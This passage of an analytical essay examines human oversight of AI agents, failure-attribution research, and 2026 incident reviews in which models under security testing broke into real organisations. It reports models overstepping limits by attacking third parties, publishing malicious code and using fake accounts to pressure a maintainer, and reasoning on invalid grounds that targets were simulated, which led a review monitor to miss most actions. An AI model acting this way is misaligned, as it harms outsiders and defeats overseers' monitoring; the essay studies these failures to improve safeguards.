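Finally, someone has to measure how many bad commands people in the role catch. Otherwise, any figure for how many careful reading would catch is a guess, as the 0.20 above was. A deployer could plant harmless test commands, as Anthropic did, and record wrong refusals as well as misses. One miss would show little about an individual, since even someone who catches 80 per cent of bad commands will miss some. The tests might also keep people alert, because commands they should refuse would no longer be so rare.

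Under Article 14 of the EU AI Act, people who oversee a high-risk AI system must be able to understand its capacities and limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. They must also be able to stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much. Another article requires deployers to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. The table compares these rules with the two roles discussed so far, using the version of the dental example in which the screen shows only a name and an assurance.

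| What the role needs | Dental employee | Tempe operator | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | Database name and the agents' assurance | Clear view of the road | Required |
| Skill | Not known | Three weeks' training | Required |
| Power to stop | Yes | Yes | Required |
| Time | A few seconds taken per command | Two to four seconds to react | No minimum |
| Tolerable number of decisions | About 400 approvals | Constant watching, with driving limited to ten hours | No limit |
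| Measured catch rate | None | Cameras that supervisors rarely checked | No explicit requirement |

The Act does more to make careful oversight effective than to make it practical. It doesn't say how many decisions one person can review, and it doesn't expressly require tests of whether overseers catch errors. Green criticized the policies in the 2021 review, including the original proposal for the Act, because none required agencies to test people and algorithms together before use. Making overseers aware of over-reliance is a weak substitute for testing, because training and warnings don't eliminate it. The Act's oversight rules also cover only high-risk systems, so they probably don't apply to an agent that tidies appointment databases.

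The dental employee's role fails on information, number of decisions and measurement, so it would be unfair to put much blame on the employee. The Tempe operator's role was better on information and power, so her conduct is easier to criticise. But she still had to watch, alone, a car that nearly always drove properly, and almost nobody checked whether she was watching.

### Adding a second reviewer

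One response to unreliable approvers is to add another. Article 14 does this for remote biometric identification. With some exceptions, nobody may act on a match until two competent people have separately confirmed it. If two reviewers each miss 20 per cent of bad commands and their mistakes are independent, only 4 per cent will get past both.

The gain disappears if each reviewer relies on the other. Suppose each believes the other will catch 80 per cent of bad commands. Each then expects their own careful reading to lower the chance of harm by only 0.133 (0.664 × 0.2), instead of 0.664. If reading still costs 75, each reviewer's blameworthiness for not reading falls from 0.166 to 0.033. Each can therefore think it reasonable to approve by habit. If both do, and each misses 86.4 per cent, about 75 per cent of bad commands get through, compared with 20 per cent for one careful reviewer. Adding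 the second reviewer has then made the system worse, and each reviewer has a better excuse as well as the diluted share of responsibility described earlier.

More generally, if the second reviewer catches a fraction q of what the first one misses, adding the second reviewer increases the overall miss rate whenever the first reviewer's miss rate grows by a factor of more than 1/(1 − q). For example, a second reviewer who catches half of what the first one misses helps only if the first reviewer's miss rate less than doubles.

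Human reviewers may also miss the same things as an automated check. In Anthropic's study, the testers caught about 15 per cent of the commands that the check stopped but only 6 of the 116 it missed, or about 5 per cent. Putting a human after the check would have reduced the misses from 116 to 110. A human who knew the check had already passed a command would probably look even less closely, and so might catch fewer than six.

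A second reviewer helps more when given a different job from the first. In Uber's original arrangement, one operator watched the road and the other recorded what the system did. The NTSB considered the second operator both another chance to spot hazards and a reminder to the driver of their job. After the crash, Uber went back to two operators, with the one in the driver's seat responsible only for monitoring the road and taking control. It also installed cameras that alert the operator and a supervisor when the operator looks away for several seconds, and limited time in the driver's seat to four hours a shift. The NTSB's view of the second operator is a judgment about one company's cars and doesn't come from an experiment, but the new arrangement addresses the temptation to let someone else watch the road.

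Keeping reviewers' decisions separate may also help. Green reports that people work better with an algorithm if they have to make a preliminary decision before seeing its suggestion. A deployer could similarly hide the first reviewer's decision from the second, and test each with different planted commands.

It also matters which commands reach the human. In Claude Code's automatic mode, when the check blocks an action, the agent normally looks for a safer route. It goes back to asking the user for approval after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. Compared with someone who reviews everything the check has passed, a person who sees a prompt only after repeated blocks has fewer decisions to make and a reason to suspect that something is wrong.

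That arrangement does not catch dangerous commands that the check wrongly passes. For deletions, a 48-hour delay may protect the records better than another approver would. Railway extended such a delay to deletions by programs after the PocketOS incident. Twelve clinics would likely notice their missing appointments well before the 48 hours ended.

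## Finding the step that failed in a pipeline of AI agents

A delay can save the records, but the dental company still has to find out where the bad command came from, or it will get another one. Engineers start with the log of the run, which lists every step in order and the agent that took it. They then try to identify the agent at fault and the step where it went wrong, a task they call failure attribution. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports that three paid experts each needed about half an hour to mark the faulty steps in a failed run of some 33 steps. Since 2025, researchers have tried to get language models to do this work instead. Most of their test runs failed at something harmless, such as looking up a fact on the web, but engineers have to answer the same question when a failure hurts someone.

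### Two rules for picking the step

Most of this research takes its definition from a 2025 benchmark called Who&When. A step is a decisive error if correcting it would have turned the failure into a success. Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, write this formally. Let Z be 1 if a run fails and 0 if it succeeds. For the agent i that acted at step t, imagine the run that would have followed if it had acted correctly there. Then

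Δ(i, t) = 1 if Z = 0 in the imagined run, and 0 otherwise

This is the but-for test, applied to one step of a log. Several steps can satisfy it, so the benchmark takes the earliest step for which Δ is 1, because later steps often just pass on another agent's mistake.

*Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a different rule for its benchmark, TraceElephant. The rule places the error at the point where failure became inevitable. If a later agent was supposed to catch a mistake and could still have corrected it, the rule places the error where that agent missed it.

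Suppose a research agent reports a company's revenue as $40 million when the source says $14 million. A verifier, whose job is to compare figures with their sources, passes it, and a writer publishes it in a report. Correcting either the researcher's step or the verifier's would have kept the error out of the report. The researcher is at fault under the earliest-error rule, but the verifier is at fault under the missed-catch rule, because the report was still recoverable until the verifier passed the figure. Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility is 1 for both of them. It is also 1 for the writer if the causal model includes the option of refusing to publish, although nobody had asked the writer to check anything.

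Each rule can hide a bad component. The earliest-error rule doesn't blame a verifier that passes everything whenever a single earlier mistake explains the failure. If a researcher agent keeps making up figures, the missed-catch rule won't blame it as long as a verifier comes after it. An engineer would want to repair both components, and the log contains enough information to identify both, so blaming only one makes the label simpler but leaves out a component that needs repair.

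The missed-catch rule also depends on more than the log. Chen and colleagues formally define the failed step as the first one after which every feasible continuation of the run fails. Taken literally, this definition doesn't pick out the verifier, because a successful continuation was still feasible until the report went out. The writer might have noticed by luck that $40 million looked wrong. The rule picks out the verifier only if we also consider who was supposed to check. Halpern singled out one forgetful doctor among a hundred in the same way, and the method carries the same risk here. If the verifier had no access to the source, it would be blamed for missing an error it had no way to check, like the approver who sees only a database name.

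Finding the failed step also requires deciding where a planner's job ends and another agent's begins. In *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe a run that failed because a web-browsing agent ignored a requirement that a place be within a five-minute walk. It was unclear whether the planner's instructions were at fault or the way the browsing agent carried them out. They propose a sensible test for agents stuck in a loop. The planner is responsible if it repeats the same instruction after repeated errors, but the other agent is responsible if it still fails as the planner keeps trying new approaches. They assign no responsibility for a mistake that a later step repairs.

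### When no single correction helps

Now suppose there is no verifier and the report contains two unrelated mistakes. The researcher gets the revenue wrong, an analyst uses the wrong exchange rate, and the client will reject the report if either number is wrong. Correcting only one mistake would not prevent the rejection, so Δ is 0 at every step. There is therefore no earliest decisive error, and the definition identifies no culprit. The Halpern-Pearl definitions were designed to handle this kind of case, and the researcher and the analyst each get a degree of responsibility of 1/2.

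The result is stranger if the pipeline also has a verifier that should have caught both mistakes. Only correcting the verifier's step would have saved the report, so that step is the only decisive error. Under the earliest-error rule, the blame therefore falls only on the verifier, although it would fall on the researcher if just one figure were wrong.

The table shows how the rules apply to these runs and to the three test cases, assuming that the second agent in the handover case had no duty to check what it was told and that the reviewers in the vote case approved one after another.

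| Run | Earliest-error rule | Missed-catch rule | Degree of responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| One wrong figure, missed by a verifier | Researcher | Verifier | 1 each |
| Two wrong figures, no verifier | Nobody | Whoever erred first | 1/2 each |
| Handover case | First agent | First agent | 1 each, including the deployer |
| Vote case | Nobody | Second reviewer to approve | 1/2 each |
| Approval case | Proposing agent | Human approver | 1 each |

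The missed-catch rule gives an answer in the vote case, but a poor one. The second approval made the release inevitable, so the rule assigns all the blame to the reviewer who gave it, simply because of the order in which the reviewers voted.

*DCFA* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tries to repair the definition of the decisive error. When no single correction would have made the run succeed, the decisive error is the step whose correction would have reduced the failure most. In the paper's example, three agents had to find the missing character in a program written in Unlambda, an obscure programming language. At step 8, a web-browsing agent brought back incomplete definitions. At step 9, the coordinating agent passed them on without checking. At step 12, an assistant used them to make up the answer "k", but the missing character was a backtick. Correcting step 8 or step 9 would have helped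 a little and correcting step 12 would have helped most, so step 12 is the decisive error.

This works when failure comes in degrees and one mistake matters more than the others. It doesn't help with the rejected report, where correcting either number alone doesn't reduce the failure at all. The score that Wang, Wang and colleagues actually calculate does break the tie, but oddly. They correct the steps in order and credit each correction with whatever it adds to the earlier ones. If all that counts is whether the client accepts the report, correcting the revenue adds nothing and then correcting the exchange rate adds everything, so the analyst gets all the blame for making the later mistake. The Shapley value, which averages over every order of correction, gives each agent half the blame.

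### Methods that allow several culprits

Qiao, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *VerifyMAS*, allow for more than one responsible agent by labeling each failed run with a set of pairs, each consisting of an agent and a type of error. A language model first checks a list of statements, such as "An agent deviated from the specified task requirements", and judges whether the whole log supports each one, contradicts it or leaves it unclear. The model then names one or more responsible agents for each supported statement only. Starting with the whole log helps the method find failures that no single agent's messages reveal, such as two agents working from inconsistent assumptions.

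For the rejected report, a set of culprits is a much better answer than none. But the set doesn't show whether one correction would have prevented the failure or two were needed, which an engineer needs to know to plan repairs.

*SIRCA* (2026) also allows several root causes. It uses 50 test runs from telecommunications work, each labelled with one or more faulty steps, and measures both how many of those steps a method finds and how many of the steps it flags are faulty. The researchers had to reduce SIRCA's answer to one step to compare it with other methods on Who&When. *Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) ranks the suspicious steps when a failure has several causes.

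In and colleagues also rank steps, but by how many experts blame them. Three experts separately judged every step of 289 failed runs. Of the steps that at least one expert marked as faulty, all three marked only 16.2 per cent, and just one expert marked 56.1 per cent. Some of this disagreement comes from different ideas of how the agents should have approached the task. One expert may expect them to search the web first, while another is happy for them to start by writing code.

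These figures are strong evidence against treating one expert's label as the truth. They are weaker evidence that most failures have several causes, since some marks made by only one expert may be mistakes. The ranking is a reasonable order in which to check steps, which is what In and colleagues recommend it for, but it doesn't measure how much each step contributed to the failure. All three experts might agree on a blatant formatting error that changed little, while only one might notice the wrong assumption that ruined the run.

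### How well automatic attribution works

Who&When contains 184 failed runs, which experts labelled over several rounds until they agreed. In 126 of them, a program had assembled the team of agents, and the other 58 come from a team that people had designed. The benchmark's original methods showed a language model the log, whole or in pieces, and asked which agent and step had caused the failure. In Liao and colleagues' comparison, which gives no method the correct answer to the task, the best of these methods identified the right agent in 59.5 per cent of the runs with program-assembled teams and 48.3 per cent of the others. The best results for identifying the right step were 17.8 per cent with program-assembled teams, slightly below the 19.1 per cent from random guessing, and 6.9 per cent with the human-designed team.

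Later methods do much better. Liao and colleagues first work backwards from the wrong answer to find the steps that fed into it, and search separately for loops in which agents repeat themselves. A language model then judges which of at most four candidate steps would have made the run succeed if corrected. Wang, Wu and colleagues break the log into subtasks and check each against a description of what it should have achieved. *ASCon* (Jiang, Ran and colleagues, 2026) trains a model on labelled runs from a different dataset, TracerTraj.

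| Method | Runs | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liao and colleagues | Who&When, automatic | 66.7% | 50.0% |
| Liao and colleagues | Who&When, hand-designed | 74.1% | 32.8% |
| Wang, Wu and colleagues | Who&When, automatic | 76.8% | 52.0% |
| Wang, Wu and colleagues | Who&When, hand-designed | 77.6% | 29.3% |
| Wang, Wang and colleagues | Who&When, automatic | – | 53.2% |
| Wang, Wang and colleagues | Who&When, hand-designed | – | 24.1% |
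| Chen and colleagues, log only | TraceElephant | 65.9% | 30.3% |
| Chen and colleagues, with reruns | TraceElephant | 66.7% | 33.3% |
| Jiang and colleagues | TracerTraj | 81.0% | 63.3% |

The rows aren't strictly comparable, because Wang, Wang and colleagues' method and those in the two TraceElephant rows use the correct answer to the task, which an investigator often won't have. For Wang, Wu and colleagues' method without that answer, Liao and colleagues list 68.8 and 45.6 per cent on the automatic runs. Several scores come from GPT-4o, a 2024 model. Current models may do better, although Liao and colleagues' own method worked better with GPT-4o than with three newer open-weight models.

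Even so, on the hand-designed teams, whose logs are longer, the best methods miss the right step about two-thirds of the time. Early mistakes are especially hard to find. On TraceElephant's runs from the same hand-designed system, Chen and colleagues' method found 52 per cent of the failed steps in the last third of the log but only 8 per cent of those in the first third. A bad plan may do no visible damage for many steps, so a tool with this weakness can easily lead people to blame whichever agent was working when the trouble showed, instead of the planner.

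A deployer can make the failed step easier to identify by keeping more complete logs. The Who&When dataset records what each agent produced but not the instructions and messages it received. Chen and colleagues judge that engineers could not reliably attribute at least 21 per cent of its failures from these logs alone. On their own 220 failed runs, also giving the method each agent's inputs and the system's design raised its accuracy in identifying the failed step from 17 to 30 per cent.

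### Where the correct answers come from

An accuracy score depends on how reliable the labels are. TraceElephant's three annotators all used the missed-catch rule. Before they discussed the doubtful cases, their agreement was 0.72 on the agent and 0.64 on the step, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. So experienced people often choose different steps, even when they share a rule and read the full logs.

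Another approach is to cause the failure on purpose. *AgenTracer* reports that the labels in TracerTraj, which it introduced, come from rerunning failed runs with changes and from inserting faults automatically. *Who&When Pro* replays a successful run exactly up to some point and then injects one mistake. The researchers made 12,326 failed runs this way and, according to *ReCast* (2026), kept only those in which the mistake turned success into failure.

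With this procedure, nobody has to guess which mistake mattered. But each run contains only one planted mistake, so a method can score perfectly without being tested on runs with two independent errors. The labels also follow the earliest-error rule, so if a verifier later in the run misses the planted mistake, the label still names the agent where the mistake was planted.

Planted mistakes can also leave traces that real ones don't. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) found that in one benchmark, ALFAgent, the agents' written reasoning stopped after the planted error. Choosing the last step with any reasoning found the error 99.7 per cent of the time. Models trained on those labels beat GPT-4.1 by 41 percentage points, but their scores fell by up to 99 points when the researchers added more reasoning after the error. TracerTraj may not have this flaw, but Jiang and colleagues' 63.3 per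 cent also comes from a trained model and deserves the same check. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) recommends reporting how far a method beats a guess based only on the labelled step's usual position in the log.

A more basic objection is that most of these methods never test their answer. The definition depends on what would have happened after a correction, but Liao and colleagues' method has a language model estimate this from the log. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) argues that reading a finished log can't separate a cause of failure from something that merely occurred alongside it. It proposes restoring the system to the moment before the suspected mistake, changing only that mistake, and letting the system run. Chen and colleagues do rerun the system, but they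 watch only the next three steps because other random variation affects the results over a longer stretch. Their reruns raised the score for identifying the right step by three points.

A rerun can also mislead if it doesn't reproduce the original run. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved a system at 24 points, restored five copies from each point and ran the same fixed script on all of them, with no language model involved. The copies from each point always agreed with one another, but they differed from the original run at 9 of the 24 points when tools failed at random 5 per cent of the time, and at 20 points when tools failed 20 per cent of the time. The saved files left out the system's position in its sequence of random numbers. Once the researchers saved that too, every copy matched the original. The final grade of the run never changed, so the differences might not have misled anyone in this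 case. Still, an investigator who compared the copies only with one another would have thought the replay was exact. Before the dental company tests what would have happened without the false report, it should check that an unchanged rerun still deletes the database.

### People who are not in the log

Engineers ask which step in the log failed, so the answer can't be the people who designed the pipeline, set its permissions or wrote its instructions. *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026), a survey of the field, defines the log as the sequence of steps under a given user request, starting state and system configuration. Those three are taken as fixed, so none of them can be found at fault. In the handover case, both rules identify the first agent, whose false statement is in the log. The deployer's decision to grant broad access was just as necessary for the loss, but it came before step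 1, so neither rule can identify it.

This leaves out a large part of what goes wrong. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) summarises a study of more than 1,600 runs in which poor coordination and poor system design did as much harm as individual models' errors. Chen and colleagues watch only three steps after a correction, partly because many failures come from the system's design, so correcting one step may not rescue the run. An agent can also fail because of earlier work it builds on. Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite an experiment in which coding agents fixed 58.9 per cent of bugs when they started from a correct version of the code, but 36.5 per cent when they started from code left by earlier repairs.

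*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that agents are sometimes wrongly blamed for failures, because a broken dependency, a mismatched permission or a badly specified task can make a correct action look faulty. It proposes rerunning the same agent with one thing changed in its surroundings to see whether the failure still occurs. If the evidence still fits several causes, the cause should be recorded as "unresolved", an answer the standard benchmarks don't accept.

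It seems feasible to ask whether a failure came from something people made, and not only which agent caused it. *Verifying the Verifiers* had people decide whether failures on a set of software tasks came from the agent or from a defect in the task. Their agreement was 0.929, where 1 is perfect. The best automated judge, which could run the code itself, reached 0.833. Deciding whether a task is defective is easier than judging whether a password was too broad, but it does treat people's work as a possible cause.

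An engineer could also add a step 0 to every log, containing the pipeline's permissions, instructions and layout, and then ask what would have happened if each had been better. But the engineer would have to drop the earliest-error rule. Step 0 comes first, so under that rule every failure that a better design could have prevented would be traced to the designers, and never to the agent that made up the figure.

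## Incident review: the misconfigured security tests of 2026

Accident investigators in aviation and heavy industry usually start with factors that failure attribution treats as fixed, such as permissions, instructions and system layout. AI companies had to conduct such reviews in summer 2026, after their models broke into real organisations during security tests. Anthropic's reviews are especially useful for comparing accounts of responsibility because the company published two different diagnoses of the same events within about six weeks.

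### Reviews that avoid blame

A blameless review assumes that people acted sensibly given what they knew at the time. The reviewers ask what each person saw and expected, then look for changes that would make the same mistake less likely or less harmful. Software companies borrowed the practice from fields like aviation and medicine, mostly for practical reasons. Engineers who expect punishment leave things out of their accounts. A manager who has found someone to blame also tends to stop looking for other causes, so the company replaces the engineer without fixing, say, the confusing control panel that led to the mistake.

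Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, developed a more formal method that treats an accident as a failure of control, not as a chain of broken parts. The investigator maps who controls what, from regulators and managers down to operators and machines, and what information comes back up. The investigator then asks which limits each controller should have enforced and what it assumed about the thing it controlled. Accidents often happen because those assumptions are wrong or out of date, even when every part works as designed. In the Tempe crash, for example, Uber's software delayed hard braking as Uber had programmed it to. Leveson avoids dividing blame because looking for fault draws attention to the people nearest the accident, and hindsight makes their mistakes look more obvious than they were.

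Blameless reviews can let culpable people escape responsibility by attributing their failures to "the system", which can't pay compensation, apologise or resign. An executive who ignored three warnings might be described as a controller with poor feedback. Defenders answer that an organisation can still punish recklessness through a separate process. That is a good answer for employees, but it is less convincing when a company reviews itself in public. The practice exists to protect people from an employer who could sack them, and a company needs no such protection from the people it harmed.

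### What happened in the tests

Each test asked a model to break into the computers of a fictional company and retrieve a hidden piece of data. Irregular, an outside security firm, built the test environments. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), events went roughly like this:

1. Anthropic told its models that they were in a simulation with no internet access.
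2. Because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, the environments did have access.
3. Neither company had carefully checked the routes to the internet beforehand, and neither was watching the runs live.
4. Anthropic had left off the safeguards that stop its public models from carrying out cyberattacks, because it wanted to measure what the models could do.
5. The models went looking for their targets, found real organisations and broke into them.

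This looks a lot like the handover case, except that people supplied the false statement.

Anthropic searched 141,006 test runs and found three incidents, involving six runs. In four of those runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with nearly the same name as the fictional company in the test. Claude Mythos 5 published harmful software in a public repository, and 15 outside systems installed it. The model then got into a security company's database. An unnamed research model broke into another company's systems, but stopped when it recognised that the company was real.

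In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had accidentally made its exercise impossible and tried to give up. The command for giving up didn't work because Anthropic had misconfigured its testing software. The model tried to give up seven more times during the run, and in the meantime broke into a third party's machine.

Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* mostly concerns the company whose name matched one that Irregular's engineers had meant to be fictional. The engineers normally check that nobody is using a name they invent, but they missed this one. Irregular usually has 48 to 72 hours to complete a round of testing, which can involve thousands of simulations. It says the incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps.

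Irregular points out that the instructions gave the internal addresses where the model should find its target, while Anthropic points out that they set no limits on where it could search. Both can be true, since telling the model where to look doesn't forbid it to look elsewhere. But Irregular's description makes the model's conduct seem worse, while Anthropic's makes the test's design seem worse.

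EDRM (2026) reports that Irregular also ran the environments behind a similar disclosure by Meta and a separate incident involving OpenAI's models. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* concludes that the problem lay in the supply chain for testing, not in four separate models. An investigator using Leveson's method would also look to a supplier that several laboratories share. But the models stayed inside the simulation in the vast majority of runs, so the supplier's mistake can't be the whole explanation.

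### How the diagnosis changed

In July, Anthropic judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". A harness is the software that runs a model in a test, and alignment means that a model reliably acts as its developer intends. On this view, the models were wrong about their situation because Anthropic had told them something false. The company was somewhat reassured that the research model, the newest of the three, had stopped by itself.

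Anthropic also invoked "blameless postmortem culture" and promised to approach the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone". Promising to make repairs is closer to accepting role responsibility than to admitting fault. It spares Irregular public blame but leaves readers not knowing what each company did wrong.

By 31 August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) had identified a failure of operational security and two faults in the models, which reasoned towards convenient conclusions and were willing to do harm to complete a narrow task. The company also admitted relying largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment.

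The full assessment in September called these faults biased reasoning and recklessness. Anthropic now regretted making strong claims about its models' beliefs based only on what they had written. Mythos 5 had written early on that publishing the software would be wrong if the internet were real. It then decided that the internet was simulated, partly because the systems gave the year as 2026. When the researchers showed other copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence separately, the copies judged 79 per cent of it to come from real systems. During the incident, only about 1 per cent of the model's actions were followed by a clear judgement that the systems were real.

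The September assessment also added an earlier event to the chain. Anthropic had trained two versions of Mythos 5, only one of them with exercises that reward a model for accepting that it can't complete a task. The version trained without the exercises did slightly worse on alignment tests, but employees found it much more usable, so Anthropic released it. Anthropic now considers leaving out the exercises a mistake.

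To test the effect of the exercises Anthropic had left out, the researchers went back to a half-trained Mythos 5 and trained it with a wider range of such exercises. This version averaged about 2.8 on a 1-to-10 scale, where higher scores mean more biased reasoning, compared with 4.1 for the released model. Because the researchers used more exercises than Anthropic had left out, the comparison doesn't show exactly what keeping the original ones would have achieved. Anthropic still hasn't found a single root cause.

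The change in diagnosis affects responsibility because Anthropic shares responsibility for the operational failures with Irregular, which had no part in training the models. The September diagnosis therefore puts more of the fault on Anthropic, which wrote it, and this makes it easier to believe than the July one. The July review also shows how the objection to systems-based analysis can prove correct without anyone intending it. All the failings it identified in the test environment were real, but by treating the models' conduct as a result of their surroundings, it drew attention away from the people who had trained them.

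### Rerunning the models

To test these explanations, Anthropic restored each run to a point before the harm, changed some of the evidence and let the model continue. If Mythos 5 had acted only because it mistook the real internet for a simulation, stronger signs that the internet was real should have made it stop.

Stronger signs that the target was real mostly didn't stop the model. At the point where it was about to commit to its plan, they raised the proportion of reruns in which it wrote that the target might be real from about 11 to 88 per cent, but it went ahead in about 45 per cent of reruns either way. It always abandoned its original route only when a message plainly stated that the system was live on the public internet, and even then it looked for a simulated way to carry out the plan in 22 per cent of reruns. The false belief that the target wasn't real may still have been necessary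 for the harm, but the model kept acting on it against a great deal of evidence.

Opus 4.7, by contrast, recognised that the company was real but assumed that the attack was permitted. It acted against the company in 69 per cent of reruns, and in 67 per cent when a record showed that the company had existed for years. The rate fell to 23 per cent with a notice that access was not permitted, and to zero with a direct instruction from the operator. Teaching models only to recognise the real internet would therefore not have corrected this fault.

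The reruns also undermined July's most encouraging finding, that the research model had recognised a real company and stopped. When the researchers restored the model to that moment, it stopped within ten actions in only 5.5 per cent of reruns, so its good behaviour may have been mostly luck. An investigator who sees a single run can easily give a model too much credit or blame, and should rerun good decisions as well as bad ones.

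Another experiment suggests a simple fix. When the researchers told the research model that it could end an impossible exercise without penalty, in every rerun it gave up within four turns of losing its original target. The lack of a way out was probably a but-for cause of this incident, and the people who designed the test could have provided one.

It is less clear how much a written limit would have helped. In July, Anthropic thought Claude would probably not have gone onto the internet if the instructions had stated which systems were off limits. In the later reruns, a reminder of the limits stopped Mythos 5 immediately 90 per cent of the time if it came just before the next action, but only 40 per cent if it came three turns earlier. The opening instructions were hundreds of turns earlier. But a limit stated at the start might have kept the model from adopting the plan at all, which the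 reruns didn't test.

These reruns are good evidence about what made harm more likely, but they can't establish what would have happened in the original incidents. The researchers mostly started from transcripts in which the model had already done questionable things, and in longer reruns, another Claude model simulated the outside world's responses. Even with nothing changed, Mythos 5 went ahead in fewer than half of the reruns from the point of commitment.

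Anthropic therefore also built a complete simulation of an impossible exercise and ran each model through it from the beginning. Across 150 runs, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82 per cent. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in 31 and 33 per cent. Opus 4.7, an older model that had attacked a real company in four runs, did severe harm in only 22 per cent of its simulated runs. The experiment shows that Mythos 5 was unusually bad, but it doesn't show that each generation is safer than the last.

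The percentages probably overstate the danger in ordinary use, because the program that ran the simulation was meant to provoke misconduct. In addition, the newer models did harm only after correctly stating that the environment was fake.

### The British replay

A separate incident at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, helps to show how much the misconfiguration mattered, because AISI had deliberately given the models internet access. AISI's *Incident Report* records 122 runs of one security exercise, in 10 of which an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. Mythos 5 was the agent in nine of those 10, out of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer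 to accept it. AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers and contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it. AISI found no real-world harm.

The same model still attacked outsiders even though nobody had left the internet connected by accident. This is strong evidence that the behaviour didn't depend on a misconfiguration, though the particular harms in Anthropic's tests did.

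*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, October 2026) describes a replay of the AISI exercise in simulation. Mythos 5 again often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if the researchers asked directly, it answered that attacking would harm real people. This is harder to excuse than anything in Anthropic's reruns, where an unambiguous statement stopped the original plan. The problem was most pronounced in Mythos 5, but the researchers found similar results in models from other companies.

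They recommend treating bad conduct in a simulation as important evidence even when the model has written that it is in one. That seems right, because Mythos 5 wrote the same thing while acting on the real internet. Good conduct is harder to interpret. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they noticed they were being evaluated. If they noticed, a replay with a newer model doesn't show what that model would have done in the original incident.

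### Applying the accounts

For the Mythos 5 incident in Anthropic's tests, let A be 1 if the environment has internet access, M be 1 if the model goes ahead, and W be 1 if someone is watching live and able to stop it. The harm is A × M × (1 − W). In the incident, A and M were 1 and W was 0, so changing any of the three would have prevented the harm.

The open access, the missing monitor and the model's conduct are all causes under the but-for test, each with a degree of responsibility of 1. If either company could have found the open access by checking, each company's failure to check also has a degree of 1. July's operational failure and September's faults in the model were both necessary, so the causal measures give no reason to choose between them.

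A company could have had a monitor in place and still missed the attack, depending on which monitor it used. Mythos 5 reached the internet after about 30 actions but published its software only after about 1,400, so there was plenty of time to intervene. Anthropic found that its new live monitors reliably catch this kind of behaviour. But one of its monitors for reviewing runs afterwards flagged only about 1 per cent of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to treat everything as simulated. When the researchers hid that reasoning, the monitor flagged about half.

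The missing safeguards were also a but-for cause, though a poor basis for criticism. Anthropic's filters would have blocked the exercise almost as soon as they processed the instructions, so switching them on would have meant not running the test. In Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's terms, that alternative had a high cost. The fair criticism is that Anthropic ran models without safeguards in an environment whose isolation it hadn't verified.

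Blameworthiness depends on whether one considers a single run or the whole programme. The programme is the better unit here, because nobody decides before each run whether to check the environment, and one check of the setup could have protected thousands of runs. Anthropic's July review found harm in 6 of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. For a single run, failing to check the access raised the chance of harm by about 0.00004, which would make both companies almost blameless. At the same rate, and if the runs were independent, the chance of at least one harmful run across the programme would be over 99 per cent.

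These rates come from hindsight, so the companies' blameworthiness also depends on what they should have expected. Irregular writes that realistic tests sometimes need controlled internet access, so it would have been sensible for the two companies to confirm which tests had it. That check would have taken little time, even with a deadline of two or three days. Live monitoring takes more work, because security tests involve many actions that look like attacks, and ordinary tools would flag most of them.

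Mythos 5's blameworthiness depends on which beliefs are used to calculate it. When the researchers paused the run and asked how likely it was that the target was real, the model answered 5 per cent. When they asked why it was continuing, it lowered the figure to 1 or 2 per cent. Its stated beliefs would give it a score of at most 0.05, and it could lower that score by giving more convenient answers. Chockler and Halpern's doctor, who should have known about the side effect, is a better comparison. A model that can recognise the evidence as real when it sees each piece separately should have given a much higher figure.

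The missed-catch rule does worst, because neither company had given anyone the job of watching the run live. If the rule covers only people or agents with a duty to catch mistakes, then there was no missed catch during the run. An organisation could then avoid responsibility by never appointing a monitor. The rule gives a sensible result only if the investigator asks who should have appointed one.

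| Account | Anthropic | Irregular | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| But-for test | Cause: no check of access, no live monitor | Cause: access left open, no live monitor | Cause: went ahead |
| Degree of responsibility | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Blameworthiness | High across the programme, and increased by the training choice | High across the programme | Low on its stated beliefs, high on its evidence |
| Missed catch | Yes, if it should have appointed a monitor | Yes, if it should have appointed a monitor | No duty to catch others' mistakes |

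The accounts are most consistent about Anthropic. As the customer, it didn't check the environment; as the tester, it gave the models false information; and as the developer, it had trained them. Attributing the failure to alignment rather than operations therefore changes which of its teams has the most to fix, but the company is still responsible. Irregular is also a cause in every account, though it had no control over how the models had learned to reason.

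The accounts disagree most about the model, but this has little effect on the fixes. Anthropic now asks outside testers to verify isolation before every evaluation, confirm that the exercise is solvable and monitor runs live. It also asks them to phrase limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than claims ("You do not have internet access"), because the instruction still applies if a misconfigured environment makes the claim false.

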